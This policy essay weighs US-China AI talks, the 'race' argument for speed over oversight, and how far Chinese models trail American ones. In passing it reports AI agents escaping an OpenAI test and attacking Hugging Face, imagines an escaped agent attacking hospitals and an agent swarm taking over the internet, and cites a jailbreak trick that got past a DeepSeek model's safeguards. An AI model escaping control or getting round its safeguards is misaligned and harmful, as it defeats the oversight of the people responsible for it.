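China did take a call over the same link in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, assured his counterpart that Trump was not about to start a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Beijing welcomed the call because it thought an American attack might be imminent.

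If an AI agent escaped from an American lab and was attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing would have every reason to answer a call from Washington. But if Chinese officials suspected that the US had launched the attack deliberately, they might not answer until they had decided how to respond. A text line could help, because an official could confirm receipt of a message without committing the government to a reply. Freeman and McFarland credit this idea to the risk researcher Christian Ruhl.

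Agreements about conduct have also failed. During Xi's visit to Washington in 2015, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give their companies a competitive advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on intent and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. The US could identify a break-in without being able to prove who ordered it or why. A promise not to knowingly release a dangerous model would have the same weakness.

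This history is a good reason to doubt that an AI hotline will work, but it does not explain the end of the Geneva talks well, because China did not suspend them over a crisis. The two governments agreed to meet again but did not do so.

### Negotiating from behind

China may also be unwilling to accept limits while the US is ahead, because a cap on AI development could lock China into second place. Kimmel sees a parallel with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be trying to reach parity quickly instead of negotiating while it is behind.

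China had about 500 nuclear warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, compared with 3,708 in the US stockpile, according to estimates in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). Its smaller arsenal gives Beijing an incentive to keep building and to stay secretive about what it has. Tsinghua University scholar Wu Riqiang argues that China puts its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others, according to Freeman and McFarland.

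Some Chinese experts also read the history of arms control differently. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, an American who met Party advisers and AI lab directors in Beijing, recounts telling one of them that the US and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build up to nuclear coordination. The expert replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Although this is a single remark, it helps explain why the Cold War example persuades Americans more than Chinese.

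Center worries that Beijing could treat American caution as an opportunity. If US companies slow down because they fear their own systems, Chinese companies can keep selling models around the world. When several American companies called for a global slowdown in September 2026, the idea was poorly received in China, KPBS reported.

China is still willing to talk, however, even though it is behind. Shanahan has recently heard Chinese participants in Track II meetings admit that they are not at parity in some areas and say that AI is too important not to discuss. The Lima pledge is consistent with this, because it did not limit how many warheads China could build. The US also resists limits, even though it is ahead, and Trump has refused to slow AI development.

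### How Washington lost interest and regained it

Gewirtz says Chinese officials were unreceptive at first when the Biden administration proposed talks on AI safety, but later came to see little downside in them. By the time the two governments agreed on something specific in Lima, Biden had two months left in office.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but says its members "didn't seem particularly interested". Gewirtz says that Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety, and that talks were impossible because the US did not want them. Both men worked for Biden and have a reason to blame his successor, but their account is plausible because RSIS warned in May 2024, before the election, that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

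Anthropic's Mythos model led US officials to take seriously a danger they had dismissed as speculation. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly. The danger now threatened American banks, and it was likely to come from China before long, since Chinese labs were perhaps months behind. By mid-May, US officials were telling the Los Angeles Times that they wanted a communication channel with Beijing.

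Chinese officials reacted less uniformly. Some of Sheehan's contacts told him they considered Mythos just another cyber problem, while others said they were shaken and wanted to talk. He got the impression that Washington was the side pushing to discuss the subject. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. China's experts therefore could not examine it themselves, and Washington was in effect asking Beijing to rely on an American company's account of the danger.

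AI agents then broke out of an OpenAI test in July and attacked Hugging Face, which gave both governments a second reason to meet. Some Americans also support talks for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché in Beijing, said that dialogue shows the US where China is going with AI, and that without it Washington could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may win over hawks in Washington, but it is also what suspicious officials in Beijing would expect to hear.

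Interest that depends on frightening events may not last. Some Track II participants told KPBS in September that the Trump administration was less engaged with their work than earlier administrations had been.

### Which causes explain the gap, and which would outlast it

The 28 months between Geneva and New York divide into three periods. For about the first eight months, Biden was in office and wanted a second round. Linkage and poor preparation were probably the main obstacles then, although the two governments did finish the nuclear pledge. For roughly the next 16 months, the main obstacle was Washington's lack of interest. Xi's offer in October 2025 to cooperate on AI suggests that Beijing would have accepted at least a meeting. Officials spent the last four months arranging the new session.

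The overdue November session is harder to explain because neither government has given a reason. Both presidents had just spoken in favour of guardrails, so a loss of interest seems unlikely. It seems more plausible that there was trouble elsewhere in the trade talks or disagreement about what the incident channel should cover, but there is no direct evidence for either.

More trust would help with some of these problems. Chinese officials would be less likely to see a safety proposal as a trap, and might answer the phone in a crisis. Agreeing on definitions would be easier if neither side expected the other to use them against it.

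Other causes would remain. Chips would still be valuable, so China would have a reason to ask for them. A new American president could still drop the talks. Most importantly, a cap would still favour whichever country was ahead when it took effect, so even a government that fully trusted its rival might refuse it.

People who have negotiated with China expect little even from talks on narrower subjects. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial (Track II) AI talks to rate 12 possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful about almost every topic. Kimmel recruited most of the 13 through his own contacts, so the result is suggestive at best.

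In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", an approach that needs much less trust. Each country would take precautions for its own reasons and tell the other about its methods, without making its steps depend on the other's. This could work for testing models or securing laboratories, because a government gains from those measures whatever its rival does, but it can't produce a limit that either government believes would make it lose the lead.

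## The argument from the risk of not being first

American leaders usually make the race argument in a sentence or two, but it rests on four separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

### How leaders put it

On September 13, 2026, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. Trump answered that the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two weeks later he predicted that there would be a winner and a loser, and "probably" no second place (Mint, *Trump's AI game plan*). But he does accept some rules. In July he told CNBC that AI needed guard rails, "but you want to do as little as possible" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026).

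Politicians in both American parties fear falling behind China on AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice-President JD Vance's warning that if America pauses to work on safety, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI run from the People's Republic of China. It also quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, who said that a country behind China on AI would fall behind "everywhere".

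Bessent has described two different dangers, China getting ahead on AI and China pulling away, and the first could mean a lead of only a month. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China were to "pull away" (Bloomberg, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

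In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He argues that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Unlike Trump, however, he concludes that American companies should slow down, though by no more than the lead they hold.

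### Earlier versions

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". The same year, China set itself the goal of leading by 2030. By 2019 Putin's view was commonplace in the world's capitals, according to *Killer Apps*, a paper published that year by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper argued that countries had more to fear from a rush to deploy unsafe systems than from falling behind.

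In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the danger of an actual race from the danger of talking about one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely. Talk alone can have these effects because people act on it. If American officials say they are racing and spend accordingly, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up, and the Americans can cite China's spending as proof that they were right.

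Companies saw early that they could use the argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance included the claim that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies" (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would hand the technology's power to adversaries with different values.

Later versions of the argument made much stronger claims about the technology. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that advanced AI would automate labour, multiply robot factories and give the leader a decisive military advantage. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027, and that America could establish a "historic advantage".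 Unlike Putin's slogan, these arguments include a mechanism and in one case a date, so readers can check the reasoning.

### The four premises

The case against slowing or restricting AI needs all of these to be true:

1. The country that gets there first gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. The rival will take the lead if that country slows down.
3. Oversight slows development enough to matter.
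4. Being second is worse than the added risk of a catastrophe.

If the first premise is false, a country loses little by coming second. If the third is false, it can have both oversight and the lead. Abiri tests three similar assumptions, but not the one about the rival, and rejects all three.

Bessent has stated the second premise: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). Whether he is right depends on what Chinese developers are trying to build and how close they are to building it. The other three premises can be tested without knowing this.

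### How a small lead might grow

The best reason to expect a large and lasting lead is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) traces self-improvement back to compute, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better training methods. The process has at least begun. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors.

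The faster AI improves, the more a fixed delay matters. Suppose a follower does everything the leader does, three months later. If the leader's models double in ability every year, the follower's models stay about 84% as capable. If they double every month, the follower's models stay only one-eighth as capable, and the follower might be unable to defend itself.

The gap would close again once progress slowed, because the follower would go through the same burst three months later. Arbel and Tokson expect progress to slow, since each further gain in a model's performance has so far taken several times more compute than the last. They also think chips, industrial capacity and electricity would eventually limit even a system that could improve itself, and China may have the advantage in some of these. The leader would therefore have to use its few months to do something the follower could not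 undo.

In cyber security a few months clearly matter. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. Instead, American developers got access first, and the makers of Firefox used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But this is weak evidence for a lasting advantage, since a later model can't exploit a bug that developers have already fixed. An attacker who had such a model first could still have stolen a great deal before the bugs were fixed.

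The military case is harder to judge. Anthropic says a government could field a new targeting or drone-coordination ability within weeks. Aschenbrenner goes much further and imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Bauschard replies that someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment. Robots might eventually do most of that work, but the rival would be building robots too.

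Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a decisive advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's arsenal, because many of its systems are not networked. As long as both countries can retaliate, neither can simply impose its will on the other. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could produce missile defences good enough to overturn this balance. Nobody has shown that it can, and a government that acted as if it could would be taking an extraordinary risk.

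### Why a lead might not last

The White House's 2025 AI plan compared AI to the space race, which America won by landing people on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no such finish line. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. Anthropic disagrees with them about the value of a lead and badly wants America to stay ahead, but it agrees that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line. Its position therefore lends little support to Trump's idea that there will be no second place.

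Competitors also learn from the leader's advances. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models built to reason at length before answering. The company said little about how it worked, but every competitor could see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Competitors can also use distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, so when the leader speeds up, they have better models to copy. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had sent its models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

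Some technologies have leaked much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, where leads have lasted for decades because so much depends on manufacturing skill. They treat these as exceptions, but the chip-printing machines support Anthropic's case more than they acknowledge, because China needs them to make advanced AI chips in quantity. A lead in chips could therefore outlast a lead in any particular model. How much that lead matters would depend largely on whether better chips keep producing better models faster than rivals can copy them.

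A third objection is that most of the gains from AI come from using it widely. CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, and countries benefited from those by building them into their industries. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that deploying AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. Mallaby makes a similar case in *The AI Trilemma*. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a scenario in which America's better model sits in a data centre answering questions while China's older one runs factories and pilots drones.

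Anthropic accepts part of this argument, saying that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. But it still considers model capability most important. If McDonald and Burrows are right, releasing a new model a month late would matter less than whether hospitals and factories use existing ones.

It is also hard to say who is ahead. James Lewis of CEPA, another Washington think tank, notes that governments in earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles. AI progress can be measured in so many ways that anyone can pick the measures that suit their story.

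### First, second or far behind

American companies may have a commercial lead in AI, which is valuable for its revenue, but customers can switch to a cheaper or better model. Arbel and Tokson say the labs swap places on the leaderboards every month. A decisive advantage is very different because it would have to survive copying and overcome nuclear deterrence, and there is little evidence that an AI lead would do so.

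The case for not falling far behind is much stronger than the case for being first. Even Bauschard, who thinks the race argument is mostly asserted, says democracies need cyber defences, drones and scientific tools that can match China's. A country a year behind in finding software flaws might be unable to protect its power grid, while a country only a month behind probably could. Keeping up is also much easier than staying first, because a close second is enough and both countries can keep up at once.

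This weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it. If AI self-improvement becomes fast enough, a one-month lag could grow into a large one, as in the calculation above. Officials who expect that have a reason to care about small leads, while those who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy do not.

### What oversight costs

The third premise is that oversight slows a country down enough to matter. Suppose a government requires 30 days of testing before a company can release a new model. The delay would use up about 8% of a one-year lead, 16% of a six-month lead and a third of a three-month lead, so officials who think China is close behind have more reason to object.

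Whether the rule lets a company work on its next model during the test matters just as much. If it does, each release comes out 30 days late, but the delays do not accumulate. If the company has to finish the test before it starts training the next model, and it makes four models a year, it loses 120 days every year.

A developer will also lose less time if it can use an untested model in its own research. But OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, before any release, so a rule that exempted internal use would save time partly by not covering a danger that has already appeared.

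The delay caused by safety testing matters more than the money spent on it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a company might spend $25 million on tests for dangerous abilities, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model such as GPT-6. It cites people at AI labs who put the total closer to 1% after counting staff, complexity and delay, and it allows another 1% for outside audits and for tracking the location of chips. With that combined 2%, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times larger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times larger.

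The blog equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If lead time grows with each doubling of the advantage, reducing the advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times shortens the lead by three to six days. These are rough guesses from a writer who favours safety rules, but even if the true loss were several times larger, it would still be small.

China is weak evidence that regulation does no harm, though some cite it as proof. Kelly and Feng, in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S*, note that Chinese companies have almost caught up despite strict rules at home, but the strictest of those rules concern what the public can read, not how fast companies may build. Abiri argues that clear rules can even speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research on this is about environmental regulation.

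Opponents of regulation can fairly reply that rules accumulate. The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of lobbying for testing mandates, reporting requirements and compute controls that would grow into a "regulatory thicket" only Anthropic could get through. Astral Codex Ten concedes that ten rules costing 10% each could change the outcome of a close race. Its larger concern is laws like the one Colorado passed in 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether the AI they use discriminates. Such laws burden the people adopting AI, so anyone who rejects the first premise because adoption matters most should take that burden seriously.

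Amodei's plan is different because it is meant to slow development. The third premise is therefore true of limits on the pace of AI, but mostly false of the testing and reporting rules that governments have actually considered. Critics overstate their case when they cite the drawbacks of slowing AI to argue against those rules.

### Weighing second place against catastrophe

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, stated the fourth premise directly when he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, the risks of AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend. He gave no numbers, and nobody knows the right ones, but an invented example can show what he would have to believe to hold this view.

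Say that a country which holds back has a 60% chance of winning and that racing raises this to 80%. Racing also raises the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 10%. Call the cost of losing L and the cost of a catastrophe D, and assume that who wins only matters if there is no catastrophe. The expected costs are:

- **Racing:** 0.10D + (0.90 × 0.20)L = 0.10D + 0.18L
- **Holding back:** 0.05D + (0.95 × 0.40)L = 0.05D + 0.38L

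Racing increases the expected harm from the catastrophe by 0.05D and reduces the expected harm from losing to the rival by 0.20L. It is therefore the better choice only if losing would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe (L > D/4).

Racing also raises the country's chance of winning without a catastrophe from 57% to 72%. Someone who thinks mainly about that outcome will want to race, even though racing doubles the chance of a catastrophe.

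The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Chance of winning, holding back → racing | Chance of catastrophe, holding back → racing | Racing is better if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% → 80% | 5% → 6% | 0.05D |
| 60% → 80% | 5% → 10% | 0.25D |
| 60% → 80% | 5% → 15% | 0.48D |
| 60% → 65% | 5% → 10% | 0.77D |
| 60% → 60% | 5% → 10% | 2.5D |

In the last row, racing gains nothing, perhaps because the rival speeds up in response. Losing would then have to be two and a half times as bad as the catastrophe for racing to make sense.

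Two people could also agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether to race, because they have different catastrophes in mind. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage came to $400 billion, racing would be the better choice under the original numbers as long as losing to China cost more than $100 billion, which seems plausible. If the catastrophe is human extinction, losing to China would have to be more than a quarter as bad as everyone dying to justify racing.

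Amodei gives the best reply in favor of racing, which is that losing might itself lead to a catastrophe if the rival is more careless. If a rival's victory adds a 10% chance of catastrophe, the other harms of losing only have to exceed 0.15D for racing to be better. If it adds more than 25%, racing is better even if losing does no other harm.

Anthropic cites some evidence that Chinese developers take less care than American ones. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But this evidence concerns misuse rather than loss of control, and the best-known case of AI agents escaping control happened at an American company.

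But racing may bring dangers that the example leaves out. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought the US was about to gain a lasting advantage. If so, a bigger American lead could make war more likely, because China would have more reason to act first as the lead came closer to being decisive.

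Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control when he writes about safety, but treating it as a weapon that governments can control when he writes about China. This is a little unfair, since Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems too. But Bauschard is right that a government hasn't won anything if it can't control its AI.

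### Staying ahead without opposing oversight

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI do not oppose oversight, though the two positions are often treated as one. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, has said he wants safety measures and wants to keep America's edge. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor that could let China close the gap. Export controls can protect the US lead without weakening any safety rule at home.

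By Astral Codex Ten's estimates, selling advanced chips to China would reduce America's compute advantage far more than safety rules would. The blog relies on projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, for how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips, the advantage would fall to about 2 times. The blog estimates that safety rules would reduce the advantage from 10 times to 9.8.

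Trump has loosened limits on chip sales to China even though he warns against anything that might cause America to lose its lead. Feng called this "a big tension". Some supporters argue that the sales discourage China from making its own chips, which could help preserve the lead. But it is hard to accept the risk that chip sales help China catch up and also say that a month of testing is too dangerous.

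The administration's advice to the companies does not fit the race argument either. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told AI leaders that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). If slowing down would give China the lead, it would do so whether the companies chose to slow down or the government made them. Sacks seems to object to government control, a respectable position that is separate from the race argument.

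Anthropic's version also has problems. The company would benefit commercially if export controls held back its Chinese competitors. Amodei asked for tighter controls in his essay, which the state-backed Global Times called a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

Anthropic argues that a lead makes caution easier, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. A lead only helps if whoever holds it is willing to slow down and use the time for safety work. Amodei is willing to do this, and thinks an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

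Anthropic said in May that America led China by "at least several months" and that tighter controls might extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. If American companies can slow down only by the size of their lead, they can't yet get Amodei's extra year or two on their own. They would have to wait for a bigger lead or persuade China to slow down as well. But Amodei thinks a swarm capable of taking over the internet could exist by September 2027, which would leave little time to wait.

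## Whether China is running the same race, and how close it is

The second premise of the race argument is that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. That depends on how close Chinese developers are to American ones, how well they could progress without American work to build on, and whether they would slow down too.

### The gap in months

The most recent estimate puts China about three months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with publicly available closed models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The first closed model to score as high as Kimi was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which did so 93 days before December 3, 2026.

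The size of the gap depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, the same method gave a gap of 64 days. No Chinese developer released a better open model over the next 29 days, so the gap grew by one day each day. It will shrink again with the next strong Chinese release.

Most other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one score, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, gives six and a half months. But Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, put the gap at two to three months in the spring of 2026.

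The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated that Chinese models were eight months behind American ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 matched American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

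The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 96%. On a private test built by CAISI, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and some have a strong reason to do so. *GLM-5.3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, notes that such rankings directly affect Zhipu's share price. CAISI works for one of the two competitors, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its private tests are harder to prepare for.

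Impressions of how close China is to the US can change quickly, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. After its release in July 2026, K3 beat the best American models at building web pages, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September.

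K3 also did much worse at attacking computer systems, the ability that had first alarmed Washington. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 real software flaws to exploit. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on such work, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

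The percentages some reports give for the gap are close to meaningless, because they depend so much on the index used. The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. Artificial Analysis publishes two indexes, and on the one Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8% below Claude Fable 5.2, the leading American model. For the other, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the two models' scores as 47 and 65, a gap of 28%.

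These measures cover only models that outsiders can test. Both American and Chinese companies may have reached the same scores months earlier with models they kept private. For released models, a gap of three to eight months fits most of the evidence. The longer estimates are probably more accurate for difficult work that a model has not been tuned for.

A lag of a few months may matter less commercially. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

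### Chips and money

China is much further behind in compute than in models. According to 80,000 Hours, the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much. China cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines, and it makes too little of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026.

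Chinese developers therefore rely heavily on American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. They buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fell just under the limits in the export rules. Smugglers bring in others. They rent the largest share in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

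Chinese companies' access to rented computing power is not secure. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Washington had tightened the rules on renting it to them, and that Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases because it was short of chips.

The spending gap is also large, though a full comparison is hard to find. Graylin says American technology companies have committed to investing more than $800 billion a year in AI from 2025 to 2027, and calls China's construction "just a fraction" of that without giving a total. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they could not easily close the gap with revenue from sales.

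People who fear a Chinese lead often point to other strengths. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, examines six popular beliefs about them and argues that each is either irrelevant or ill-informed. Three of the beliefs concern what goes into building AI, and Qian has an answer to each:

- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the US, but it is short of chips to plug in.
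- **Researchers.** Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up about 1.1% of the text on the web, so labs in both countries train on largely the same material.

Graylin answers the second point by saying that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. That could matter a great deal over ten years, but a shortage of chips matters more over a six-month pause.

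### How much China takes from American models

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone, but the actual gap is half that. Many in Washington think distillation explains the difference.

On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting abilities from American models. The agencies called the copying "industrial-scale", The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's models in three months. If that figure is right, the agencies' description of the scale is plausible.

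Beijing called the accusation groundless. But in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The two answers are compatible if Beijing was objecting to the word "malicious". Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

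Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, about as much as having four times as many chips would.

The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's answers give a new model a quick start at reasoning, but that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress and losing them would not slow it much. Graylin is also sceptical that distillation explains this progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and labs everywhere distil each other's models. His figures show that Chinese labs can do original work, but not how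 much of any particular model came from copying.

Better evidence may come soon, because Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months if such measures hold. Raschka's figure of 93 days doesn't show this yet, but Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro before the defences had much effect. If the gap grows, it will be hard to say why, because Washington restricted chip rentals at almost the same time.

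### What an American slowdown would do to China

If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, slowing American developers also slows Chinese ones. In a simple example, developers in both countries improve at the same rate until the Americans cut their pace by half. If Chinese developers needed nothing from the US, they would gain on the Americans each month by half a month of progress, measured at the old pace. If half of Chinese progress depended on new American work, Chinese developers would slow by a quarter and gain only a quarter of a month.

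The time China would take to draw level is the gap divided by how much it gains each month:

| Gap at the start | No progress depends on the US | Half depends on it | 80% depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months | 65 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 80 months |

Nobody knows which column is right. The table depends on how fast China would move, and the estimate that distillation closes half the gap only describes how far behind China is. The effect would also take time to appear, because Chinese developers could keep distilling American models that were already public.

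Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead. Amodei would limit any slowdown because he thinks Chinese projects would otherwise "pull ahead". But once Chinese developers had caught up, they would have nothing better to copy and would have to find the next advance themselves, with far fewer chips. They might still do it, particularly if the prospect of leading attracted more money, but they would probably progress more slowly than when they were following.

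This argument works best for a slowdown that includes the companies' internal work. Only delaying releases would preserve their private lead and give Chinese developers less to copy. If the companies stopped all development for years, China would overtake them even if it depended heavily on their work, as long as it could make any progress on its own.

### What Beijing and Chinese companies want

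China's national plans are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan, mentions neither superhuman AI nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most kinds of mental work. Transformer describes it as a programme for spreading AI through industry, boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has also made no concerted effort to pool compute for one large project.

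Some company leaders are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model sounds much like what American labs are attempting. But Zhipu had raised only around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

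Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots. He puts this down to Beijing's priorities and to the limits the industry faces. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, likewise says that betting everything on scale would make little sense for labs short of chips and capital. This makes the plans less reassuring, because labs that chose their strategy for lack of chips and capital could change it if they got more.

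Others expect Beijing to race once it understands what is at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI. Claims of a secret state project go back to 2017, when Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

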